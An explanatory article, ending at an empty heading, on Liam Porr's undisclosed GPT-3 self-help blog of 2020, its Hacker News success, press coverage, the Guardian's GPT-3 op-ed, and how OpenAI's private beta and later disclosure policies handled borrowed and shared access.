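# Liam Porr's GPT-3 blog and its rise to the top of Hacker News in 2020

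## How Porr made the blog with GPT-3

In July 2020 Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a self-help blog under the pen name Adolos. He generated most of its text with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that summer, and did not tell his readers. The first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", rose to number one on Hacker News, a technology forum. On 3 August, after about two weeks of posts, Porr revealed how he had made them.

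Almost everything publicly known about Porr's method comes from Porr himself. He described it in a post on his personal blog, *My GPT-3 Blog Got 26 Thousand Visitors in 2 Weeks* (2020), and then in an interview with the journalist Karen Hao for MIT Technology Review. Most later coverage was based on Hao's article, *A college kid's fake, AI-generated blog fooled tens of thousands* (2020). Neither Porr nor Hao names the PhD student who ran the model for him.

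### GPT-3, the private beta and Hacker News

A user gives GPT-3 the opening of a text, called the prompt, and the model returns a continuation, called the output. During training, the model learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and stored them in 175 billion adjustable numbers. It uses these numbers to calculate how likely each of some 50,000 words and parts of words is to come next. The Verge's *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* (2020) reprints an example from James Vincent, in which "truck" and "alarm" are much more likely to follow "fire" than "lucid" or "elvish". The model picks one word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the article is done.

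The model normally picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability, which is why one prompt can lead to many outputs. Each piece it picks feeds into every later calculation, so two articles that first differ by a single word can end up on quite different subjects. Users control the spread with a setting called the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three pieces are possible, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, those probabilities stay the same at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, which makes the outputs more predictable and more alike.

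On 11 June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's program send prompts to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its output (OpenAI, 2020). The public could not download the model that summer. To use the API, a person needed a key, a secret string of characters that identifies an account. The API was in private beta, a trial open only to approved applicants. Porr filled in the application form, a short questionnaire about his intended use, and was still waiting for an answer when the blog ended.

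Hacker News, which belongs to the start-up investor Y Combinator, lets users submit, upvote and discuss links. According to its FAQ, the site ranks stories roughly by dividing their points by a power of the time since submission. A new link that collects votes quickly can therefore overtake an older one with more points, although user flags and moderator decisions also affect rankings.

### From headline to finished post

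Porr believed that GPT-3 could change how people write, but he thought few would accept this without proof. Manuel Araoz, an Argentine programmer, had already tried something similar in mid-July, when he published an article on his website about posting GPT-3's sentences on a bitcoin forum. At the end, Araoz revealed that the experiments had never happened and that GPT-3 had written the account of them. He had prompted it with the biography from his website, a title, some tags and a summary. He tried fewer than ten outputs and published one whose style was close to his own. Porr thought the reveal made the article interesting and that the generated part was poor without it. He wanted to know how such a text would do if readers weren't told that GPT-3 had written it.

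Porr began each Adolos post with a headline. He scrolled through Hacker News and the blogging site Medium to see what was doing well in productivity and self-help, then put together a similar headline. *Students AI written blog fools most humans and rockets to the top* (Griffin, 2020), a lightly reworked version of Hao's article, gives "Boldness and creativity trumps intelligence" as another headline made this way. A few headlines did not work out, but Porr found the process easy as long as he kept to the right topics.

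He then wrote an introduction and added a photo. The headline and introduction formed the prompt, and no other instructions were necessary. GPT-3 continues the pattern of the text it receives, so after a self-help title and a few sentences in the same tone, the most likely continuation is more self-help.

Porr gave the prompt to the PhD student, whom he had found by asking around among AI researchers at Berkeley. The student ran it through his own account, and GPT-3 returned several complete versions. Porr chose one and pasted it into his blog on the newsletter platform Substack. Neither Porr nor Hao says how many versions he usually had to choose from. The number matters because choosing is a kind of editing, and the best of twenty articles makes the model look better than the best of three.

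Porr estimated that the first post went viral only a couple of hours after he had the idea and found the student. He also estimated that he could write five titles and introductions in an hour, and that GPT-3 had made him more than five times faster at this kind of writing. These are his impressions, as he did not time himself against a control.

Porr told Hao that GPT-3 was "quite good at making pretty language" but weak at logic, so he looked for a popular category that doesn't require much rigour. Self-help suited him because its claims are mostly personal. In *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (TechTalks, 2020), Ben Dickson observed that the posts read like accounts of private experience, which makes inconsistencies easier to hide and the claims hard to dispute. One post he examined starts with the plateaus a writer runs into, moves to a friend's troubles in Marine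 boot camp, then has the author recalling his own time in boot camp, and ends in the business world. The switch from the friend to the author can pass for loose storytelling in a motivational essay, though most readers would notice a similar switch in a news report.

### Which words were Porr's

The overthinking post shows how hard it is to separate Porr's sentences from the model's. Porr supplied the title and photo and, by his own account, wrote the introduction. Yet in a 2021 *California* magazine article, Laura Smith quotes the opening lines as the work of a robot: "In order to get something done, maybe we need to think less." The passage goes on to suggest that thoughts can obstruct the creative process and that people sometimes work better when they shut out the world around them. If Porr followed the method he described, he wrote at least the beginning of this passage, and Smith wrongly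 attributed it to GPT-3. Porr had appeared on the magazine's podcast and may have told her something different, but she doesn't report that in her article. The original prompt would show which sentences he wrote, but he did not include it in his confession.

GPT-3 is more likely to have written the definition that The Verge quotes from the same post than the opening lines. Labeled "Definition #2", it says that "Over-Thinking (OT) is the act of trying to come up with ideas" that somebody else has already thought through, and that this usually leads to ideas that are impractical or worse. Hardly anyone uses the word that way. The definition also differs from the opening lines, where the problem with thinking is that it gets in the way of creative work. The passage keeps the form of an explanatory article, down to the abbreviation, but changes the meaning of its central term. GPT-3 probably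 introduced that change, unless Porr's introduction was unusually long.

Accounts differ on how much Porr changed the generated text. Hao's article, in the copy dated 14 August 2020, describes every post as a "direct copy-and-paste" from one of the outputs. Two days later, The Verge reported very little editing. Neatorama's *When A Fake, AI-Generated Blog Becomes A Hit* (2020), a summary of Hao's article dated 18 August, says "little to no editing", and Griffin's version in September uses the same phrase. Neatorama and Griffin are unlikely to have chosen the same words by chance, so MIT Technology Review may have softened its wording soon after publication, though neither mentions a correction.

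In a footnote to his confession, Porr wrote that he left the text as unedited as possible but made occasional small changes where an error would have been a "dead giveaway". GPT-3 had once credited a Bob Dylan quotation to Ralph Waldo Emerson, the nineteenth-century essayist, and had made simple grammatical mistakes. Porr's edits changed very few words, but they removed the errors most likely to make readers suspicious, so the number of edited words understates how much they helped the blog pass as human writing.

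Accounts also differ slightly on how the prompts reached GPT-3. Hao reports that Porr wrote a short script to feed the headline and introduction to the model, and that the student ran it. Porr complained that he had to send prompts and adjust settings by hand, through messages to the student, because the student would not give him the API key. Both accounts could be true if the student ran the script each time Porr sent a new prompt. Either way, Porr could not try variations freely, because each attempt required work from the student.

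Dickson suspected more human involvement. The other posts he read were visibly worse than the one that had topped Hacker News, and one of them contained the remark "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another." He argued that GPT-3 had no information about where its output would appear, so Porr would have needed extraordinary luck to get that sentence from it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because bloggers often write such sentences, and a model trained on many blog posts can produce one without any information about the particular blog. A mention of blogging in Porr's introduction may also have led to the sentence. Random sampling and a choice among several outputs would produce some of the uneven quality anyway.

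Dickson wrote that a proper check would require the temperature, the output length setting, and the exact introduction to each post. Someone with access to GPT-3 could then run the same prompts and compare the results. A rerun would not reproduce the posts word for word, because GPT-3 picks words partly at random, but it could show whether articles of that quality were typical of GPT-3 or rare.

Porr said that each post on Adolos came from a single GPT-3 output. His next well-known GPT-3 project, an opinion article published by the Guardian in September 2020, was edited far more heavily. Porr supplied the prompts, and he told Smith's magazine that the editors spliced together the best parts of several outputs.

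### The run of posts and the two confessions

The overthinking post went up around 20 July, if Porr's "two weeks" is exact; Dickson places it in mid-July. The archive of the Adolos address, which now carries Porr's later newsletter *Nothing but Words* (2020), gives exact dates for the final stretch:

| Date (2020) | Title |
|---|---|
| 26 July | The reading habits of successful people |
| 27 July | What I learned from trying to be too productive |
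| 28 July | The link between exercise and productivity |
| 31 July | What makes a master isn't success, but expecting failure |
| 1 August | The struggle of ambitious people |
| 3 August | What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics |

Hao described the posts as nearly daily, which slightly overstates their frequency in these last nine days. The titles closely follow Porr's formula. Each post also has a subtitle, but Porr did not say who wrote the subtitles. Two of them use "its" instead of "it's", a mistake that seems more likely to come from a student in a hurry than from GPT-3. On 1 September Porr relaunched the site under his own name and stated in the subtitle that he, not GPT-3, had written the announcement.

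Porr wrote the 3 August post himself too. "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics", subtitled "Sounds fishy...", addressed Adolos's followers and described his actual procedure as if it were hypothetical. Input, an online magazine, described this as sort of coming clean. Porr also explained there that the pen name is Dolos, the Greek god of deception, with an "A" in front.

Porr published the plain version on his personal blog the same day. He said he had spent two weeks promoting a blog written by GPT-3, described his own part in the work, and conceded that the posts wandered off topic, repeated themselves and showed "traces of illogic". He expected the trick to anger some people but was not much troubled by that ("but whatever"). Near the end, he disclosed that he had never had access to GPT-3 and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for it so that he could leave the PhD student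 alone. He also linked to the other text, where he said he had "revealed the joke" to his subscribers.

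## What Hacker News readers and the press made of it

The overthinking post received 198 points and 71 comments on Hacker News, according to Ben Dickson's article in TechTalks. The press also repeated two figures from Porr, who said the blog had more than 26,000 visitors in two weeks and gained about 60 subscribers. Anyone can check the points and comments against the public thread, but the visitor and subscriber figures come only from Porr, whose confession gave no breakdown by post or by day. The unit of the traffic figure is also uncertain, because Porr wrote of visitors over two weeks and Dickson of views in one week. A count of views includes repeat visits by the same person.

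The number of subscribers is the best public measure of how many people wanted to keep reading GPT-3, because subscribing required an email address. The blog had 60 subscribers out of 26,000 visitors, or about 0.2 percent, though this ratio is rough because Porr did not say how many of the 60 came from the first post. Points, comments and visits are weaker evidence of interest. A Hacker News user can give an article a point without opening it, and one person can write several comments, some of which may respond only to other comments. A visitor may have left within seconds of loading the page.

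### What it takes to reach number one

Hacker News discounts a story's points by its age, and *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives the formula as it stood seven years before Porr's post:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Age has the larger exponent, so every story eventually sinks. Under this formula, a two-hour-old link with 51 points scores about 1.9 and ranks above a six-hour-old link with 198 points, which scores about 1.6. The site may have changed the exponents by 2020. According to the Hacker News FAQ, a story's rank can't be derived from votes and time alone.

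Hacker News has down arrows for comments but not for stories, so the post's 198 points don't reflect the views of readers who thought it was poor, unless they flagged it. The score also depends on luck in the first hour, because a few early votes can put a story on the front page, where many more people see it and can vote for it. One unrelated story was submitted three times within two days. The first two submissions got 6 votes between them, and the third got 437.

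Porr wrote that readers enjoyed the post so much that "they voted it above dozens of other human-written articles". It did rank above them for part of a day in July. According to Input, one of the stories below it was an NPR piece on doomscrolling, the habit of endlessly reading bad news. Porr's post ranked higher because it was gaining points faster for its age, not because voters had compared the two. The writing, topic, title or time of posting could explain the faster gain.

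### The discussion under the post

Most of the thread is about commenters' own trouble getting things done. One long exchange starts with a user who says they work best when tired, a remark they call "a little tangential". The replies move on to deadlines, hangovers, late-night study and attention deficit disorder. Another user, who mentions not having read the article yet, recommends planning tasks in advance with the list-making software Trello.

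Other commenters had clearly read it. One quoted the post's advice on getting into the habit of creative thinking ("the best way is to just do it!") and added, "Such actionable advice! Much wow!" Another replied that the advice really was actionable. One commenter objected to a sentence about logic and reason, saying that creativity also involves intuition. One reader was amused by the "highly meta introduction", in which the author decides to write an article about the subject after thinking about it lately.

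In the most careful reply, a commenter restated the post's advice as a rule: think only about new ideas, not those other people have already thought through. The commenter objected that a person would need enormous learning to know what others had already settled, and that anyone without it would keep working out the same ideas again. They were arguing with an odd definition of overthinking that GPT-3 had probably introduced. This reply is better evidence than the votes that the text could pass as human, because the commenter had understood the strangest idea in the post and treated it as somebody's considered opinion. Another commenter suspected that people who write such posts have only small lapses in productivity and so give useless advice to those with serious ones.

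At least two commenters suspected that a machine had written the article. One wrote, "I think this was written by GPT-3." The other wrote, "This is either something written by GPT-3, or the human equivalent," and complained of "zero substantive content". The second commenter was told that the remark "punches below the belt" and "isn't acceptable in a community like this", and that critics should be civil and give reasons. Two shorter comments, "Nice try GPT-3" and "This text generated by GPT-3", may refer to the article or may be jokes about a fellow commenter. In another comment, someone asked whether GPT-3 was the biggest thing since Bitcoin, which looks like a reference to Araoz's experiment.

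There were therefore between two and four correct guesses, depending on how one reads the jokes, which roughly matches the "three or four" in MIT Technology Review. Porr wrote in his confession that "only ONE PERSON" had noticed, then admitted further down that he had lied. One person had contacted him to ask, and a few Hacker News commenters had also guessed. Four comments out of 71 would be just under 6 percent, but this doesn't measure how many readers were suspicious, since some could have suspected a machine and closed the page without commenting.

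Porr found it funny that the community had downvoted the people who were right. Users may have had reasons other than disbelief for doing so. The Hacker News guidelines, in their 2026 wording, discourage insinuations of shilling (promoting something covertly) or astroturfing (faking popular support) because such suspicions are usually mistaken and degrade discussion. Users might downvote an unsupported accusation of machine authorship on the same principle. But the person who complained of a blow below the belt does seem to have believed the author was human, since the complaint assumes there was someone to insult. Downvoted comments also appear in faded type, so later readers were less likely to notice the correct answer.

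### "Fooled tens of thousands"

The headline on Hao's article of 14 August said that the blog "fooled tens of thousands". The only published figure of that size is the number of visitors, so the headline counted every visitor as someone who believed a person had written the blog. The Verge was more guarded. Its subheading described proving that AI could pass as a human writer as Porr's aim, and its report mentioned that several commenters had guessed correctly. The reporter hoped that they would have spotted the AI, but conceded that with so much "not-great writing" online, the post might pass as content marketing.

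Business Insider made the strongest claims, in *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020). It reported that "people who thought it was real" had upvoted the post, although nobody had asked the voters what they thought. It also described the post as "generated entirely by artificial intelligence" and said that Porr only had to feed in a headline, but by his own account he had also written the introduction, chosen among several outputs and corrected the errors most likely to give him away. Business Insider did print the downvoted accusation and the rebuke, which let its readers see that somebody had noticed.

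Dickson reviewed this coverage the following week and thought the press had misread nearly every number in it. He first objected to the word "fake", which appeared in every headline he checked. He argued that "AI-generated" would have been more exact, because Porr had spread no false news and bloggers often use pen names. This argument works for the general advice in the posts but less well for the autobiographical passages, such as the narrator's memories of Marine boot camp, because nobody had those experiences and readers had no way of knowing that.

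Dickson then counted 22 comment threads under the overthinking post and found only one that endorsed its points. He concluded that the topic had attracted the community more than the article had. The discussion supports his conclusion. Most people used the post to talk about themselves, and the closest anyone came to praise was a remark that the article "neatly sums up" something the commenter had been thinking about. This seriously weakens Porr's claim that readers enjoyed the writing. His claim that the writing passed as human is less affected, because people who argue with an author or mock him also assume that he exists.

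Porr wrote the title himself, and Dickson thought it explained many of the clicks. This is a serious objection because Hacker News users see little more than the title before deciding whether to click or vote. But a good title would not have protected an incoherent article for long. Readers could have flagged the story, and more of them would probably have complained in the comments. The generated text had to be good enough not to spoil the title's effect, which is a lower standard than being good enough to reach number one by itself. To separate the effect of the title from that of the text, someone would have had to put the same title on an article by a human amateur and compare the results.

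Dickson's objection about the traffic is hard to answer. He wanted to know how many visits went to the famous post, where the visitors came from, how many returned, and how many left after a single page. He suspected that traffic had jumped while the post was at the top of Hacker News and then dropped to almost nothing. When he searched Twitter for the blog's address, he found that many of the accounts sharing it in mid-July were bots that repost whatever tops Hacker News, and that hardly anyone had shared the other articles. The archive of Porr's site is consistent with his suspicion. The five posts from 26 July to 1 August have 16 likes in total, while Porr's 3 August post about what he would do with GPT-3 if he had no ethics has 17.

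Dickson also suggested that many readers would not have heard of GPT-3, because the post was about creative thinking. That may be true of visitors from elsewhere, but it is unlikely for those from Hacker News. Programmers were widely discussing the model that July, and commenters joked about it without explaining the name. Hacker News readers were better prepared than most people to recognise its writing, which makes the small number of accusations somewhat more impressive.

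His last complaint was that nobody could reproduce the experiment without Porr's prompts and settings. Some people doubted Porr's confession. One user suggested that Porr had written the overthinking article himself and was now watching people debate whether a machine could have done it. Publishing the prompts would have done much to settle this. Dickson, who was looking for signs of a machine as he read, conceded that the post stayed on topic and resembled the work of a non-professional writer, which is roughly what Porr had claimed for it. But rerunning the prompts could only test the writing, since it could not recreate the front page of Hacker News on a particular day in July.

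### One success among many attempts

The press wrote about one post from roughly two weeks of posts, and Porr had picked each post from several outputs. Such selection can make an unreliable method look dependable. If each post had a 5 percent chance of reaching number one, a blogger who published ten would have about a 40 percent chance of getting there at least once (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

The objection is weaker in Porr's case because his first post was the one that succeeded, so he did not have to keep publishing until something worked. There may still have been selection among experimenters. Other people had access to GPT-3 that summer, and if some of them posted generated articles that nobody read, journalists would have had no reason to write about them. Controlled tests, in which people judge human and machine texts without knowing which is which, avoid this problem.

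The later posts cannot show that GPT-3 wrote worse than a person would have, since most new blogs by humans also go unread. Porr later reopened the Adolos site as the newsletter *Nothing but Words* and published six pieces there under his own name, the last on 21 October. As a crude comparison, his pieces have 26 likes in all, or a little over four each, while the five GPT-3 posts have about three each. The two sets are too small, and the audiences too different, to rank the writers, but they do show that reaching number one on Hacker News and getting international press coverage brought Porr very little lasting engagement.

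The newsletter covered practical uses of language software, such as writing marketing copy and finding news early on Twitter. Porr had also become more sceptical of some of the excitement. He subtitled a September piece on whether GPT-3 could replace software developers "Twitter hype is at it again", and in October he promised to explain why "text digestion is so much better than text generation".

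### The Guardian's robot

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion article headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, had commissioned it after reading an AI-written bedtime story, as Tobitt reported in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (2020). Porr ran the prompts, which called for an opinion piece of about 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. The prompts also included an opening in which the narrator says it is not human and cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Porr generated eight essays, and Fontanella-Khan combined the passages she found most thought-provoking. Within three days people had shared the article more than 46,000 times.

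Porr had hidden GPT-3's role on Adolos, whereas the Guardian announced it in the headline and described the human contribution in a note at the end. According to the note, the editors had cut lines and paragraphs and rearranged some of them, and editing had taken less time than it does for many human op-eds. But the newspaper published neither the edits nor the eight original essays. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that outsiders therefore could not judge whether the model or the editors deserved more credit. It quoted the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the procedure to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had written Hamlet. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, called the article "an absolute joke" and said that the eight essays would have been interesting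 to see.

In TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI*, Dickson estimated how much of GPT-3's output the editors kept. Eight essays of 500 words make 4,000 words, and the published article had slightly more than 1,100, or a little over a quarter. The 500 words is the length the prompt requested, so the actual total may have been higher or lower. Dickson added that no publication he had worked with had ever asked him for eight versions of an article so that it could choose the best parts. They reject an article if they don't want it.

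Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that the outputs had varied widely in style and argument, cheeky in places and earnest in others, and that she wanted readers to see the range. She thought one essay alone would have been fine but would have left out too much, and all eight would have been too many. She also considered the editing normal, since editors look for the best arguments in human submissions too. This is a reasonable way to make a good article but a poor way to show what GPT-3 can do, because joining passages from separate essays hides whether the model could sustain an argument from beginning to end. She called the article representative of GPT-3's best outputs, which leaves open how good the typical output was. A link to the unedited essays would have met Leufer's objection without burdening other readers.

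Janelle Shane, a research scientist who had access to GPT-3, generated twelve essays to see what the Guardian's editors might have had to choose from. Most of the text was not particularly human-like. Her essays were not the eight the Guardian used, so they cannot show how much bad material the editors removed, but they give some reason to think that the selection mattered.

Within days, The Guardian published an opposing view, *A human wrote this article. You shouldn’t be scared of GPT-3*, in which Albert Fox Cahn called the software "quite impressive" but thought the threat to people who write for a living was largely imaginary, "at least for now". He also argued that GPT-3 was useless without human inputs and edits. The model does need a prompt. But if Porr's account of the Adolos posts is accurate, they are evidence against the claim about edits, because Porr changed only a few words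 and the first post still drew a long discussion.

Charlie Beckett, who directs a journalism and AI project at the London School of Economics, was milder than most of the critics. He told Tobitt that the text was "a reasonable piece of journalism" and a good example of people supervising such software. He objected to the headline's "scary robots" and to how late the article mentioned the humans. Porr also qualified the headline's account, telling Smith's magazine that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim".

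## What the borrowed access showed about OpenAI's private beta

Porr used GPT-3 without OpenAI's approval, so his blog was a small, unplanned test of how well the private beta limited access to the model.

### From GPT-2 to the API

OpenAI first held back a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. It knew that some researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to gain time for a public discussion. Some critics called the decision a publicity stunt, as VentureBeat recalled in 2020, and others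 said it hurt scientists who lacked the means to replicate the work.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it could not know of every threat. When its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version 6.72. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. After that, anyone could download GPT-2, and OpenAI could not withdraw it.

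OpenAI released GPT-3 in stages by increasing the number of users instead of the size of the model. It gave three reasons for offering the model only through an API: sales would pay for research, most organisations could not run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse. VentureBeat put GPT-3's memory requirement at more than 350 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. The third reason, misuse, matters most for Porr's blog. OpenAI considered an API "inherently safer" because it could close an account if someone found a harmful use, but could do nothing about a downloaded copy. The commercial and safety reasons both favoured an API, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each counted.

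### Whether the blog broke the rules

OpenAI said in its launch post that it would end access for "obviously harmful" uses, such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing. Its FAQ also listed intentional deception. A copy of that FAQ dates from 31 July 2020, three days before Porr's confession.

Adolos did not involve harassment or radicalization. It was hardly spam either by OpenAI's later definition, "unsolicited bulk content" (OpenAI, 2021), because Porr published about one post a day on his own site, for people who clicked a link or subscribed. Astroturfing requires fake supporters, and nobody has shown that Porr used false accounts to vote for his posts or praise them.

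Porr's deception probably gave OpenAI grounds for ending access, although it was a mild case. He hid GPT-3's role on purpose, under a pen name taken from a god of deception, and later admitted to "tricking people". The FAQ listed deception among uses that "cause physical or mental harm to people". OpenAI probably meant any deliberate deception, not only deception that injures somebody, because the same list included spam, which rarely injures anyone. Under the narrower reading, it is hard to name a victim, since most readers lost a few minutes to advice about productivity. OpenAI could have closed only the PhD student's account, because Porr had none.

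### What OpenAI could check

A developer like OpenAI can try to control who gets an account, what they say they will do with it, who else uses the account, and where the output appears. The beta was strictest about who got an account. OpenAI wrote in the July FAQ that it had "individually vetted" its users. The student had passed this check, and there is no public sign that OpenAI was wrong to approve him.

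Applicants also described their intended use. The student's answers aren't public, but he is very unlikely to have mentioned Adolos, because Porr estimated that the first post went viral within hours of him having the idea. Even honest applicants can only describe the plans they have when they apply. If the student had written that he wanted to see what GPT-3 could do, the blog might have qualified, since OpenAI's launch post invited people to help "explore the strengths and limits of this technology".

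Neither the launch post nor the FAQ mentioned users who run prompts for other people, though the beta's full terms may have. Some indirect use was normal, since companies built applications on the API and OpenAI did not vet each of their customers. Smith, for example, wrote a short story with AI Dungeon, a game that used GPT-3, after Porr told her the general public couldn't use the model directly. OpenAI could question the company behind such a game and ask it to add limits. It couldn't do the same with a student who passed messages back and forth, because it presumably didn't know about him.

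OpenAI had the least control over publication. No known public rule from July 2020 required bloggers to tell readers they had used GPT-3, and OpenAI could not see what happened to an article once the student had sent it to Porr.

OpenAI could have inspected Porr's prompts, since the model ran on its computers, but they consisted of a self-help headline and a few friendly sentences. A blogger who planned to credit GPT-3 would have sent the same words. The blog was deceptive because Porr didn't disclose on Substack that he had used GPT-3, and no filter on prompts or outputs could have detected that. The amount of text would not have stood out either, as one article a day is very little, even if Porr generated several versions of each. OpenAI could in principle have searched the web for text that its model had produced, and the top post on Hacker News would have been an easy match, but someone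 would still have had to open the page and notice that it didn't mention GPT-3.

### Whether staged access worked

On one view, the blog shows that OpenAI's approval process failed. The company had not yet decided whether to give Porr access to GPT-3, but he got to use it anyway by asking around at Berkeley. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) writes that a developer that admits only selected users cannot fully monitor whether they share their access, for example by sharing a screen or a password. She adds that researchers tend to share downloaded models within their own circles, and Porr likewise found his helper in such a circle. Solaiman doesn't conclude that restrictions are useless, because they still make unapproved access harder.

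Others could reasonably say that staged access worked, because it put considerable obstacles in Porr's way. The student kept the key, so Porr depended on him for every prompt. With his own key, Porr could have published several articles a day for months. OpenAI could also have stopped the blog by closing one account, which would have been impossible if Porr had been running a downloaded model.

Both views probably overstate the importance of the borrowed access. If OpenAI had approved Porr in July, he could have published the same posts under the same pen name, only faster, and his readers would have been no better informed. The approval process would have protected them only if Porr had described his plan honestly on the form and OpenAI had rejected him for it. Readers lacked the protection of a clear disclosure rule, which would have had to apply to approved users as well.

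Porr defended himself in his confession by saying that the private beta existed "so the community can show OpenAI new use cases", which the company could then encourage or look out for. OpenAI had given a similar explanation, writing that it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology. Porr also had a practical excuse for the secrecy, because telling readers would have ruined the test. But the community OpenAI had in mind consisted of people it had approved. Porr's readers never agreed to take part, and he could have stopped after the first post, which had already given him his answer. In his favour, he made the borrowed access public himself.

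OpenAI does not appear to have responded in public. Porr told Hao that the company might be upset with him. But he was running prompts for the Guardian within weeks, though Smith doesn't report whose account he used.

Without a response from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether the company learned anything from the blog. The timing of its next rules is only weak evidence that it did. By 18 September 2020, OpenAI had revised its FAQ to require a review of every application before launch. Reviewers asked who the end users were and how open-ended the application was, because tools that produce large amounts of text from any prompt were "especially susceptible to misuse". OpenAI did not mention Porr. VentureBeat reported that the company had offered the beta free for the first two months, and a company about to sell the service more widely would have needed such reviews anyway.

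The reviews might not have covered Adolos anyway. Packt's *Going live*, part of a later handbook for GPT-3 developers, says that OpenAI counted an application as live if it served the API's outputs to more than five people. The blog had thousands of readers, but the student passed outputs only to Porr, and neither of them had built an application.

### The disclosure rule and the end of the waitlist

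OpenAI eventually adopted a *Sharing & publication policy* that allows people to publish writing made partly with the API if they put their own name or their company's on it. They must also disclose the AI's role "in a way that no reader could possibly miss" and explain, in a foreword or somewhere similar, who did the drafting and editing. Adolos would have broken this policy by using a pen name and not disclosing GPT-3's role. The Guardian's article might have broken it too, because authors are not supposed to present a text as wholly generated by an AI, and the newspaper's headline said that a robot had written "this entire article".

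The policy is undated, but other documents help narrow down its date. In an earlier copy of the *Sharing & Publication Policy*, OpenAI tells developers of social media applications to get approval through an "App Review" before they start. That copy probably predates 9 November 2022, when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2023). In *Should I mention openai in articles?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that was last active on 28 June 2022, a user complains that the terms of use require a mention of OpenAI "in everything I do", so some form of the rule existed by then. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had launched the policy "several years ago", which may mean 2021 or earlier. There is no evidence that the policy applied to Porr.

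OpenAI had a similar guideline for applications. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, Harish asked whether developers had to name the company. The answer was no, but they could not mislead users into thinking a human was replying.

Not everyone could find these requirements. In a December forum thread, *Do I have to add a disclaimer to text taken from ChatGPT?*, joehall (2022) replied to another user, "I've looked and can't find anything like that." Enforcement was also difficult because OpenAI still could not see where people published its model's text. Detection software would have helped only a little. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's outputs, but OpenAI considered it too inaccurate to use alone and expected larger models to be harder to detect. The disclosure rule therefore depended mainly on honest authors. But if somebody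 reported a blog like Adolos, OpenAI would no longer have had to argue about whether anyone was harmed, as it would have under the 2020 wording.

On 18 November 2021, about fifteen months after Porr's confession, OpenAI removed the waitlist for developers in supported countries, so someone in Porr's position could sign up and start the same day. The company credited better safeguards, including a free content filter, reviews of applications and monitoring for misuse. A year later it also stopped requiring developers to register applications, and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI was now putting less effort into deciding who could use its models and more into monitoring how people used them. Monitoring works better against hate speech or malware, which are visible in the text, than against a harmless article that doesn't disclose its use of AI.

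OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy, and undisclosed blogging in July 2020 looks like such a case. That count includes only the people OpenAI caught, and the company itself asked what kinds of incidents it might still be missing.

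OpenAI had also changed its mind about long texts. It had at first capped output length because earlier influence operations had relied on long misleading articles written by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. In a passage closer to what Porr was doing, OpenAI wrote that fully automated copywriting could benefit the people who publish it and still be "bad for the information ecosystem as a whole". A rule about harm to people does not deal with this well, because each reader is harmed very little.

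### Shared and resold access

OpenAI continued to give selected users early access to some new models. In December 2024 it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to models including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted them to safety research, prohibited them from sharing their access, and allowed OpenAI to read their prompts and outputs to check that they complied. Terms like these would have prohibited the student's help regardless of what Porr published. OpenAI's *Guidelines* for its developer forum, however, only prohibit users from sharing their API key, which the student never did.

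A developer can close an account for breaking a ban on sharing, but only after finding out that someone else is writing the prompts. This was still a weakness in 2026, and by then some people were selling access. That November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency, which attributed the falling cost of such attacks mostly to widely available hacking software that attackers could combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

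The student who helped Porr was doing a favour and had good reason to keep it small. A reseller earns more with every customer, although heavy traffic also makes the developer more likely to notice. Martin's report doesn't give the number of attackers who bought access or the number who used open models, so the size of the resale problem is unclear. Stricter account checks could hinder the buyers but wouldn't affect attackers who run an open model on their own machines, just as OpenAI could no longer stop anyone from using GPT-2 after November 2019.

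## How Porr's predictions about machine-written content have held up

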